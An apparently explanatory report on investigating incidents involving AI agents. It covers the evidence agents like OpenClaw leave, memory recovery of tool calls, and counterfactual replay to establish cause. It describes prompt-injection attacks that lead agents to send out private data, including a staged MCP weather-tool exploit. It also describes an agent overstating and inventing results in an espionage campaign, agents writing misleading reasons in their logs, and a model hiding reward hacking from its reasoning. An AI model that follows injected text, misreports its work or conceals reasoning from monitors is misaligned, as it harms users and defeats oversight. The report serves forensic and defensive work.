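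The essay predicts that when a team cannot reconstruct what an agent did, the most fluent guess will replace a finding, especially as a disclosure deadline approaches. That risk is real, but Microsoft's crash dump explanation for Storm-0558 shows that it also exists without agents. Companies can also have forensic debt without agents. The invented file server's audit log covered only one folder, so the company had this debt before it had an agent. The essay ends by directing readers to a website on agent forensics, so its author has some interest in the problem being large.

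It gives four reasons for thinking the existing method no longer fits. An agent chooses its actions, it uses many credentials instead of one account, it acts faster than people can follow, and companies deployed agents before anyone built logging for them. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for keeping evidence about groups of agents, adds a fifth reason, that the system under investigation may have produced the record.

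### An actor that chooses

Both test-machine experiments and the attribution chain rely on software behaving the same way under the same conditions.

Investigators have always dealt with human intruders, who make choices that nobody can rerun. An examiner can still usually establish which files an intruder opened, even without knowing the intruder's reasons. Malware is not entirely predictable either, since much of it waits for an operator's commands.

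The premise still holds, but in a narrower form. The choice now takes place inside software that the company authorized. The agent's code does not specify the act, and perhaps nobody at the company intended it. Tests also become harder to interpret. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. If the examiner gives the invented agent the same document again and it ignores the paragraph, that is only weak evidence that the paragraph did not mislead it on Tuesday.

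### Many credentials

The examiner worked out much of the original intrusion by searching for one employee's name. Common artifact types suit this kind of search because Windows ties a program to a logon session and Microsoft 365 puts a user in each audit record. But an agent may have separate credentials for a model provider, several cloud services and the company's own servers, with no common name to search for.

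Service accounts posed this problem long before agents did. The Salesloft Drift investigators traced a software credential across hundreds of companies, but many organizations have never been good at this. SANS, a security training organization, suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days, presumably because the answer usually takes a long time to find.

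An investigator with a list of the invented agent's credentials would need to run three searches instead of one, which is little extra work. Requests are harder to trace when people share the agent. If 30 salespeople use it, all their requests reach the file server under one service account, and the server cannot record whose request led to the archive. Shared web applications have long had the same weakness, although their own logs often identify the user. Agents are making the problem more common. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the person who granted it.

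### Machine speed

Investigators have often judged account activity against human speed. For the BlackFile thefts, Google advised checking whether an account had opened more files than a person could browse. An authorized agent opens that many files every working day, so the check no longer distinguishes theft from ordinary work on the agent's accounts.

Speed harms the reconstruction much less, because the examiner reads the log afterward. Cybersecurity News describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion that had left more than 17,000 logged events. Its team used AI agents to rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team estimated that this took hours instead of days. Investigators who rely on AI agents need an alternative, since a provider's model may refuse to process evidence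 of an attack. SANS asks security leaders whether they could switch to their own computing capacity if that happened.

Fast actions can be hard to put in order across machines. Suppose the 7-second limit from the original intrusion also applies between the agent's server and the file server. An agent that takes five actions a second takes 35 in 7 seconds, so an action on one machine could have come before or after any of the 35 or so that the other machine logged in the 7 seconds before it, or the 35 or so in the 7 seconds after. An identifier that appears in both logs would settle the order, if the software recorded one.

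Speed gives responders more reason to worry, because an agent may finish before anyone can disable it. But the human thief in the original intrusion had also finished hours before anyone noticed. Speed is the weakest premise in the argument that the forensic method has failed.

### Logs built for something else

A super-timeline mostly contains actions on files, programs, accounts and connections, not the words that steer an agent. The operating system can record that the agent's process opened 43 documents, but even a log of every system call would not show which sentence influenced the agent. Sardianos and colleagues call this "a mismatch of abstraction, not of coverage".

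The software around the model could record more but often doesn't. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), a blog post, describes many deployments that log only high-level status events. The invented agent might write "evening documents processed" at 00:12 and nothing else. An examiner would know from that line that the agent finished, but not why it took one course over another. According to Microsoft, another cause is that developers protect users' privacy by logging little, keeping logs only briefly and anonymizing what people type. Those defaults also remove evidence of what data the model accessed.

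However, a well-configured agent can leave a fuller record than a human intruder does. From OpenClaw's session transcripts, Gruber and Hilgert recovered timestamped tool calls, their results and some text about the model's reasons. *Forensic Debt* itself recommends keeping ordinary logs, because without agent-specific records they are "often all you'll have".

The premise is true of many companies' agents today, but it depends on software and settings that a company can change before an incident. Better logging would still leave some gaps, because OpenClaw does not store the complete context the model received, and the provider decides how much of the model's reasoning to return.

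### A record that the suspect produced

DFIR's safeguards, such as clean tools and central log servers, work best when the suspect does not control the system that records the evidence. Sardianos and colleagues assume instead that "the record is produced by the suspects". Their threat model includes an agent that expects an investigation and writes misleading reasons for its actions, and a dishonest logging component that omits, reorders or invents entries.

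Intruders with administrator rights have long been able to alter logs, and Sardianos and colleagues cite a 1998 paper on keeping secure logs on untrusted machines. The risk also depends on which part of the system writes the log. In OpenClaw, the program around the model saves the transcript, so the model cannot simply leave out a tool call. An agent that can edit files might still be able to change the transcript later, unless something prevents it.

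The premise is strongest for what a model writes about its own conduct. If the invented agent's evening summary reads "sent the files the auditor requested", that is a statement from the party under investigation, and a matching hash would not show that it is true. The examiner can check a logged tool call against the firewall's record of the transfer, but has no independent record for checking the agent's stated reason.

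### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, while the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not give its evidence.

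No single party held all the evidence. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and notifying affected organizations "as appropriate", but it could see only how the group had used Claude. The attackers had their own system, which tracked progress between sessions, and the victims had whatever their servers had logged.

Anthropic's report doesn't describe the victims' logs. The attackers relied on stolen credentials and common security-testing tools, so those logs probably held familiar artifacts such as logins and database queries. A victim with good records could have built a timeline and treated the case as an ordinary intrusion. But it could not have seen the operators' instructions or worked out which steps the model had chosen, and the unusual speed might have been its only sign that a model was involved.

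Nelson and colleagues had noted in April that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than its customers, because it can compare events across all of them. In this campaign the attackers were customers of the provider, Anthropic. A victim may have had no contract with Anthropic, and so no agreed way to get the records that explained its breach.

Anthropic took the sustained rate of several operations per second as proof that the model was working without a person directing each step. The agent's freedom to choose did not prevent attribution, because investigators could still look for the people who had picked the targets.

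The campaign supports the concern about self-written records more strongly. Claude kept detailed notes on the services it had found and the credentials it had collected. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An examiner who counted every credential in those notes as stolen would have overstated the loss, even though nobody had tried to deceive an investigator.

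### The Binance theft of 2026

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the incident report that the company published five days later:

| Date | What Binance reported |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the credentials, but the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. |
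| September | A second engineer downloaded malware during a fake job interview. |
| October 20 | The attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. |
| October 29 | The attackers used stolen credentials to start the theft, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. |

This is a conventional timeline of devices, credentials and dates. The first losses took only minutes, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours later. Although this pace hurt the response, Binance worked out a sequence of events going back to June.

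Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because of the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Every other step was familiar, and "none of it required a model". That seems a fairer reading than the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, which blames vibe coding, or having AI write software. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered program, but a fake copy of any popular tool might have worked as well.

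The events of October 20 matter most for the method's premises, but public accounts give few details about them. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques. That phrase does not establish whether the tool chose any of its actions. If the attackers only passed commands through it, it was a hijacked administration tool, and ordinary account and connection records might explain what happened. If they gave it a goal and it worked out the steps, investigators would also need its inputs and tool calls.

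Binance's initial account may change. On November 24, Bulusu (2026) reported in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that the exchange had hired three outside firms to review its security.

The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, which North Korea denies. As in the espionage campaign, outsiders got into the victim's systems and left a trail of stolen credentials that investigators could follow. Neither case tests the method on a loss like the one in the invented example, where the author of the misleading paragraph never entered the network and the agent used only the permissions it already had.

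## What AI agents leave behind as evidence

Suppose the misled agent in the invented example was OpenClaw. The examiner has an image of the small server it ran on and needs to know which files record what the agent did on Tuesday night. Gruber and Hilgert catalog those files in what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

### An image after every action

The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13, a version of Linux, and carried out predefined actions, including setting up the agent, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events, and having it start subagents (temporary helpers that take on part of a task). After each action, they made an image of the disk.

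A program compared each image with the one before it and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files, and checked the contents against what they had sent the agent.

An examiner in a real case doesn't know what the user asked for, but can look in the same places. Nearly everything is in .openclaw, a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The runtime logs, which record the program's internal events, are in the system's temporary folder.

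| Artifact | What it holds | What happens to it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning text the provider returned | Deleting a session renames the file |
| Configuration and backups | The model, permissions and messaging channels | Backups preserve earlier settings |
| Memory files | Facts the agent has saved, in daily notes and a longer-term file | The agent or a user can edit them |
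| Scheduled-task files | Each job's definition, and the times and outcomes of its runs | Each run adds an entry to the history |
| Subagent register | Each subagent's task, start and end | OpenClaw removes entries on completion or, by default, 60 minutes after creating them |
| Runtime logs | The start and end of runs and tool calls, and sometimes the tools available | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |

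### Reading the transcripts

Session transcripts are the richest source of evidence. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw adds ".deleted" and the time of deletion to the transcript's file name and removes the session from its index. The transcript stays on the disk, but an examiner who works only from the index would miss it.

A message labeled "user" in a transcript may not come from a person. When the main agent starts a subagent, the main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript as user messages. An examiner who took the label literally could blame an employee for an instruction that the main agent wrote. The examiner can avoid this by using the session identifiers to link the subagent's transcript to the main agent's.

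The messages people send to an agent sometimes identify them better than other records do. OpenClaw stores each Telegram message with the time and the sender's name and Telegram user number. If the 30 salespeople in the invented company gave the agent its tasks through Telegram, an investigator could use the transcript to tell them apart, even though the file server recorded only one service account.

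A transcript can also contain more than the user saw. With some models, including Google's Gemini, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer, without the reasoning text and tool details. A tool call in the transcript therefore doesn't prove that the employee knew about it.

### Settings, schedules and short-lived records

The configuration backups help establish what the agent could do on the night of the incident. Each backup records when the settings last changed, so the examiner uses the latest one from before the incident to approximate the settings in force that night. Comparing successive backups might show that the invented agent gained permission to run programs in May and to send files in August.

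An agent's scheduled-task files show what it was set to do without a new request. A task can run in the main conversation or in its own session, so an examiner who reads only the main transcript may miss some of the agent's actions.

The runtime logs are easy to lose because OpenClaw deletes old ones when it starts logging, early in its startup, and again if someone changes the logging settings. In the invented case, an examiner who images the agent's server on Wednesday morning should still find Tuesday's log, but restarting the agent on Thursday would delete it. The team should copy the temporary folder before anyone restarts anything.

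By Wednesday morning, the subagent register would have lost its entries from the night before, so an empty register is weak evidence that the agent worked alone. The subagents' transcripts often remain, and the main transcript should contain the tool calls that started the subagents.

### From a tool call to an independent record

OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result. The runtime log uses the same identifier for the start and end of the call. For the invented archive, the examiner might find these records:

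| Time (UTC) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 23:52:06 | Session transcript | Tool call 8f21, a command to run the archive program on the file server |
| 23:52:06 | Runtime log | Start of call 8f21 |
| 23:52:07 | File server audit log | Start of the archive program by the agent's service account |
| 23:56:42 | Session transcript | Result of call 8f21: exit code 0 after 276 seconds |
| 23:56:42 | Runtime log | End of call 8f21 |

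An exit code of 0 normally means a program finished without reporting an error. The transcript therefore contains both the command and its outcome, unlike the file server's audit log.

If the runtime log contains a call that is missing from the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. This check is limited because OpenClaw writes both files on the same machine, so anyone who controls that machine could alter both. It also works only while the log survives.

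The file server's audit log is more independent because it is on another machine. It doesn't contain the identifier 8f21, so the examiner has to match the records by command, account and time. That is easy for a single archive operation that lasted more than four minutes. It would be harder if the agent had opened 43 documents with nearly identical commands in ten seconds. On Casey's scale, the transcript alone would rate about C2, and agreement with the file server's log could raise that to C4.

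### Sorting actions by origin

Once the examiner knows what the agent did, the next step is to trace each important action back to what prompted it. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into four classes, illustrated here with the invented company:

- Directly instructed: a salesperson asks the agent to send a price list to a partner, and it sends the list.
- Interpreted: a salesperson asks it to "help the supplier with the audit", and it decides to send three contracts.
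- Autonomous: the agent deletes old files to free space, although nobody asked it to.
- Indeterminate: the surviving records don't show what led to the action.

To choose a class, the examiner works backward from the tool call to the message, memory entry, schedule or earlier reasoning that led to it. Scheduled jobs need particular care because a job that runs at midnight has no user message just before it, even though an employee may have requested it three weeks earlier.

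The misled agent is hard to classify under this scheme because an employee had asked it to handle requests in new documents, and an outsider had written one of those requests. "Interpreted" is probably the closest class, but that label omits the outsider's role, so a report should also identify the document that contained the request. A separate problem is that the agent's reasoning text may not truthfully explain its choice.

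### The same request, different traces

When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a notes file of things the agent should check periodically. The two methods leave traces in different places, so an examiner who looked only at the scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

They identify three sources of this variation:

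- Sampling: a language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different tools.
- Context: OpenClaw assembles the model's input from files that change over time, so the model may not receive quite the same input twice.
- Outside services: a website or calendar may return something different on each run.

The first source matters even if an examiner restores every file on the agent's server. The examiner may have no control over the third source, because the outside service has since changed.

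Configuration files, credential stores, folder layouts and patterns of file creation were the same in every run, while the agent's reasoning text, the sequence of tools it used and its own memory entries varied. The "patterns of file creation" presumably refer to files that OpenClaw's own code creates, since the reminder request did not always produce a scheduled job.

Despite this variation, the examiner can rely on the catalog for where OpenClaw stores transcripts and what their fields mean, but not for which tool the agent will choose. If the company wants to test whether the outsider's paragraph could have caused the loss, it should run the agent many times on copies of the original files and report how often the agent obeyed the paragraph. Even if the agent obeyed in 18 of 20 runs, that would show only that the paragraph could have caused the loss, not that it did so on Tuesday.

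### What the model had in front of it

OpenClaw builds the model's context from files on the agent's server. Before each request, it combines instructions, memory, earlier messages and tool descriptions and sends them to the model, but it doesn't keep a complete copy of what it sent.

The examiner can rebuild part of the agent's context. At the start of a session, OpenClaw's instructions tell the agent to read the two most recent daily memory files, and the program inserts the longer-term memory file. A report in the session index may list which files the program inserted and how many characters came from each, but that report can be missing or may cover only the latest state.

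The transcript can supply older versions of some files. If the agent read a memory file at 21:00 and rewrote it at 22:00, the transcript's tool calls and results may contain the text from both times. The transcript would not record an edit that an employee made in a text editor. If a salesperson added "always grant suppliers' requests" to a memory file on Tuesday afternoon and deleted the line on Wednesday morning, the file's modified time would show a change on Wednesday, but the deleted line might be recoverable only from a backup or deleted data on the disk.

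When a conversation outgrows the model's context, OpenClaw replaces older material in the context with a summary and marks the place in the transcript. The full messages may still be on disk, but the model is no longer working from all of them. If an early message contains a warning against sending customer data, an examiner can't assume the model still had that warning when it made the archive.

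It is also difficult to reconstruct which tools were available to the model. Some runtime log entries list the tools OpenClaw offered it, but without identifying the session. The examiner has to match these entries to a run by how close they are in time, and they are lost if the log is lost.

A report on the invented agent should therefore list which inputs investigators recovered and which they could not. Investigators may have good evidence that the model received the supplier's paragraph, but a claim that the model received no other relevant instruction would be much harder to defend.

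### Five planes of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort agent artifacts into five planes, each covering one aspect of the agent. They call the planes the brain, the DNA, the memory, the ears and mouth, and the hands. The body analogy only serves to make the planes easier to remember.

Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with two studies from 2024. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) examined a framework in which several agents work on a task by exchanging messages. The other study, by Evangelos Dragonas and two colleagues, examined the ChatGPT mobile app. The table uses Gruber and Hilgert's summary of all three systems.

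| Plane | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text in transcripts | None recovered | No reasoning text on the phone |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona files, credentials | Agent definitions and model settings in scripts | Account details, preferences, custom instructions |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files and a search index | Conversation in working memory only | Saved chat history |
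| Communication and input/output | Messages and attachments | Encrypted connections to OpenAI | Messages, images and voice recordings |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls, scheduled jobs, subagents | None recovered | Almost none |

The reasoning and action planes were empty or nearly empty for both older systems, but for different reasons. The ChatGPT app sent its requests to OpenAI's servers and ran no tools on the phone, so it left little there for an examiner to find. The app may well store more today.

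AutoGen's agents did act, but the cells are empty for two reasons. AutoGen dropped its runtime logging from version 0.2 onward, and Walker and colleagues did not look for reasoning text or structured records of actions as separate kinds of evidence.

Walker and colleagues asked whether an examiner could tell a person's prompts from an agent's. They gave AutoGen three tasks on a Windows 10 virtual machine: write a program that counts prime numbers, write an email selling car insurance, and show code that might crash a program. The disk and network traffic clearly showed that someone had used AutoGen, but the researchers found little outside working memory that would help attribute a particular output. A company that switched off such a machine before capturing its memory could therefore lose the best evidence of which agent had produced what.

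All the AI-specific artifacts from the two earlier studies fit into the five planes. This is a fairly weak test because the planes are broad and the comparison used published lists rather than a new examination of either system. The scheme is more useful as a checklist. An examiner who has found the invented agent's messages but nothing under "knowledge and recall" knows to look for memory files.

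Gruber and Hilgert acknowledge other limits to their study. They tested some of the main functions of one fast-changing program on one operating system. They did not examine companion devices, network traffic or the machine's working memory, or test how long the traces survive in ordinary use.

### Tool calls in working memory

*With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that gap. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing tools, calling them and returning results. The paper presents MCPRecon, a program that recovers MCP messages from a memory capture when the logs are missing.

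MCPRecon first finds the processes that probably belong to the agent and its tools. It then searches their memory for fixed phrases that MCP uses, extracts the text around each one, and discards anything that is not a valid MCP message. A request and its response carry the same identifier, so the program can pair a tool's inputs with its output.

Satter and colleagues tested two coding agents, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor, each with three tool setups. They gave the agent in each of the six combinations one prompt that asked what tools it had and two that made it use them. MCPRecon recovered messages for all 18 prompts when they captured memory separately for each combination, but for only 12 when they ran everything on one machine and captured its memory once at the end.

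Later activity had probably overwritten the earlier messages. Satter and colleagues warn that a missing message is not evidence that a call never happened. The invented team therefore has another reason to capture memory early and to stop the agent from taking on new work, as long as that doesn't close the process.

The recovered messages may lack timestamps, which makes them hard to place in a super-timeline. MCPRecon orders them by identifier, but the underlying message standard does not require identifiers to increase. Without other evidence, an examiner may be able to say safely only that a call took place between the start of the process and the memory capture.

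Satter and colleagues also staged an attack with an altered weather tool. The tool behaved normally three times, then added hidden instructions to its fourth answer. These told the agent to find a settings file in the user's project and pass its contents back in another weather request. The attack succeeded with Composer 1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the four models they tried. The user could see that the agent had read a file and made a slightly odd second request, but the rest was in collapsed sections of the screen.

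This attack shows why an examiner needs the full inputs and outputs. A log that recorded only "weather tool used" would make the theft look like a repeated request. The complete messages would show the instructions in the tool's answer and the private data in the next request. MCPRecon can recover these messages only if the agent's software keeps them in memory as readable text, and it will not find calls to built-in tools that bypass the protocol.

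Memory can also matter when the model runs on the user's computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) studied Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs for running models, by comparing disk images from before and after their use and capturing memory during conversations. It notes that memory may hold prompts that never reach the disk. These programs are not agents, but an agent can use one instead of an outside provider, and investigators then have no provider to ask for a second record.

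### Coding agents on ordinary computers

Practitioners have begun to document the files that coding agents leave on their users' machines. *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 01*, the first article in a series by the security company Intrinsec, covers OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Later articles cover Codex and Claude Code.

Files with similar names can contain different evidence. Intrinsec found that Codex's history file records each user prompt, its time and a session identifier, but not the model's replies. An examiner who collected only that file would know what the user asked for but almost nothing about what the agent did.

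Claude Code saves prompts in a history file and keeps session logs in separate project folders. *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, which lists the files that the timeline tool IRFlow searches, includes both locations. It also lists two folder names for Claude Desktop because the developers renamed the folder. A collection script that checks only the current name could miss an older conversation.

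*Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, points out that only ordinary file permissions protect Claude Code's session logs from tampering, so an intruder who controls a developer's computer can edit or delete them. The post recommends adding the logs to the files that teams routinely collect and setting an alert for any deletion or bulk modification. Such an alert could miss a change to a single line, so the examiner still needs an independent record to compare with the logs.

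### Early collection tools

Gruber and Hilgert released artifact-examiner, an open-source program that reads an OpenClaw installation, with their study. It merges transcripts, logs and configuration changes into one timeline, traces subagents to the session that started them, and flags differences between logs and transcripts. In the hypothetical case, it would save the examiner from matching hundreds of identifiers by hand.

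*AgentDFIR*, an open-source project, covers 12 products, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. It copies their files into a package with hashes and a custody log, builds a timeline, and can export that timeline to Timesketch or Plaso. It also gives each action one of six states:

| State | Basis |
|---|---|
| Requested | A person asked for the action |
| Reported | The model wrote that the action took place |
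| Observed | The transcript contains a tool call |
| Corroborated | Independent computer or network records confirm the action |
| Contradicted | Computer records show that the action did not take place |
| Unknown | There is too little evidence |

The distinction between "reported" and "observed" is especially useful. The hypothetical agent's own summary of the transfer would count only as "reported" unless its transcript contained a matching tool call.

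The label "contradicted" requires more caution. Before accepting it, the examiner should confirm that the computer's records would have captured the action. The invented server's audit log covered only one folder, so the lack of an entry for a file outside that folder would not contradict the agent's account.

The evidence can also be hazardous to the examiner's own tools. If the team asks another language model to summarize the agent's transcript, the supplier's misleading paragraph could mislead that model too. AgentDFIR treats text in the evidence as data, never as instructions, and neutralizes invisible characters that might hide a command. A team that passes AgentDFIR's output to a language model still needs its own safeguards.

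AgentDFIR is a small project with six stars on GitHub. It can generate artificial practice incidents, which give a team an easy first test of the tool. The team should also plant known events in a real agent's files, because the developers may have built the same mistaken assumptions about a file format into both the tool and its artificial incidents.

Collecting everything raises a privacy problem because a personal agent's transcripts may include medical appointments or family messages unrelated to the incident. Hur, Shin and Min (2026) developed STAFT, which replaces each trace with short tags for the action, its target and its apparent intent. A hash links the tags to the sealed original, so an investigator can start with the tags and request the full trace only if it seems relevant.

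STAFT was tested on 150 agent traces, and it cut the volume of text by 98.5% in the 50 that involved prompt injection. In a smaller test with 18 planted secrets, an adversary who had the tags and the original task recovered none of the secrets, compared with 10 when ordinary software had masked only names and other identifiers.

The tags also narrowed six possible sources of an attack to three, and the true source was among those three for 94% of traces, compared with the 50% expected from choosing three at random. The tags therefore preserve useful information, but they don't identify the source on their own. In the invented case, they might point the examiner to the day's new documents, but the examiner would then need permission to open the original trace and find the supplier's paragraph.

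## Establishing why an agent acted

Suppose the company's examiner finds the false supplier's paragraph in one of the 43 documents the agent read on Tuesday night. The agent's memory file also contains a line from an employee, "always grant suppliers' requests". The company wants to know what happened, what caused it and who is accountable. Sardianos and colleagues argue that current practice conflates these questions, although each has its own standard of evidence.

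A timeline can show only what happened. It would show that the agent read both texts, ran the archive program at 23:52 and sent the file about six minutes later. The address in the paragraph matches the one in the firewall log, so the agent almost certainly took it from the paragraph. But the entries would look the same whether the agent obeyed the paragraph only because of the employee's line or would have obeyed it anyway. The company needs to know which, because deleting the line would be a poor fix if the agent would have sent the records without it.

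### What the agent wrote about its reasons

The transcript may contain a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before it acts. In the invented case, it reads: "The supplier needs the customer records for an audit, so I will send them." The trace doesn't mention the employee's line, but a model can leave out something that influenced it, so the omission doesn't show that the line had no effect.

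Researchers call reasoning text faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. They can't easily observe those steps, so they usually look for inconsistent behavior, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. For example, they may put a hint in the prompt and check whether it changes the model's answer. They may also ask two opposite questions, because a model might say that one river is longer than another, then agree to the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. In the paper's tests, which used standard questions without planted hints, models trained to reason before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

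*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers shortened a model's reasoning, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it. They found that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model, so a faithfulness score from exam questions is a poor guide to what an office agent did one night. The review also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor, which in the invented case might be the employee's line.

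Training can make a model more likely to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

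In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may be quite different for other models.

These figures can also be used to estimate how strongly a trace that doesn't mention a shortcut suggests that the model didn't take one. If the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, such a trace would have had a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favor of no shortcut at the start of Google's run (1 / 0.112), but only about 2.7 by the end (1 / 0.364). An examiner who doesn't know a model's training history can't tell which figure is closer to the correct ratio for that model.

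The transcript may omit some of the agent's reasoning, since a provider can return a summary or nothing at all. Some reasoning may never become text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts.

Sardianos and colleagues therefore treat an agent's account of itself as an artifact "requiring explanation, not testimony". Their proposed design stores the account with the other evidence but never counts it as a link between cause and effect.

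There is a good case for reading the text anyway. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a model checking another model for reward hacking in coding tasks could be far more effective when it read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, even if the monitor was the weaker model. An investigator can likewise use reasoning text as a lead. If the invented agent had written that company policy was to grant suppliers' requests, the examiner would know to search the memory files for that policy.

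An agent's stated reason for acting is a lead that investigators still need to check. They can test a claim to have stolen credentials, such as Claude's in the 2025 espionage campaign, by trying the credentials, but they have no equally direct way to check a stated reason.

### Replaying the episode

Counterfactual replay is a stronger test of cause. The examiner reruns the recorded episode many times with one element removed and counts how often the harm recurs. To test the employee's line, the examiner would:

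1. restore the agent's files, memory and settings to their state before it read the line
2. run the agent many times with the line in place, using recorded tool responses so that it doesn't send the records again
3. run it as many times without the line
4. compare how often the agent tries to send the records

For a harm *φ* and an event or agent *X*, Sardianos and colleagues define the effect of *X* as

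*v(X)* = *P(φ)* − *P(φ | X removed)*.

Suppose the invented agent tries to send the records in 16 of 20 runs with the line and in 4 of 20 without it. The effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points. The agent varies from run to run, so another 20 runs would probably give a slightly different figure, and the examiner should report an interval. At the usual 95% level, it would run from about 35 to 85 points. With 200 runs of each kind and the same rates, it would narrow to about 52 to 68.

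Sardianos and colleagues would call something a cause only if the lower end of the interval exceeded a threshold stated with the finding. With a threshold of 40 points, the 200 runs would support a causal claim, but the 20 runs would not.

This result still leaves some doubt about Tuesday, because the agent sometimes sent the records even when the line was absent. If the line never made the agent more cautious, it was necessary in 60 of every 80 cases where the agent sent the records. The report could then put the probability that the line was necessary on Tuesday at about 75%.

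### What a replay needs

The examiner can run this test only if someone recorded enough at the time. Sardianos and colleagues list the model's exact version, its sampling settings and random seed, and every tool response. The examiner also needs the agent's instructions and memory as they stood that night. Even a full record may not be enough, because an agent that takes a different path in the replay may make a tool call that the original agent never made, and there will be no recorded response to it.

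The invented company's model provider may change the model without notice. In such cases, Sardianos and colleagues recommend withholding the causal claim, because an interval from a different model would be meaningless. They say the largest gap in their proposal is the question of when a replay is valid.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a replay can go wrong without anyone noticing. They saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools failed at random and a fixed script replaced the model. They then restored each snapshot and compared what followed with the original run. The snapshots had matching hashes, but the restored runs differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points with a 5% tool failure rate, and at 20 points with a 20% rate.

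The snapshots did not include the random number generator's position, so tools failed at different moments in the restored runs than in the original. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, so an examiner who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the generator's position, every restored run matched the original.

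The final outcome was the same in every run despite these differences, and the experiment involved no language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors would change a finding about a real agent. It is still reason enough for the examiner, before removing anything, to replay the unedited episode and measure how closely the replay matches the record.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting before the event in question if the examiner wants to measure its total effect. If the examiner instead restored the server to its state at 23:57 and then deleted the employee's line, the agent would find a finished archive of customer records and no reason for it. The examiner might learn little from its behavior about what it would have done if the line had never been there.

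Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe changes that are more informative than deletion. Replacing the employee's line with a harmless one of the same length would test whether its content mattered or just the amount of text. The examiner could also keep the supplier's paragraph word for word but present it as a message from the user. A large rise in obedience would suggest that the agent normally distinguishes between the two sources. In a 2026 study they cite, relabeling the source of identical wrong claims raised models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

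Software for such tests is new. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents an open-source program that makes the agent choose again at one step and measures how the outcomes change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it was validated on only two artificial causal models. They found no reports of how closely earlier methods' replays matched the original runs.

### When removing one agent changes nothing

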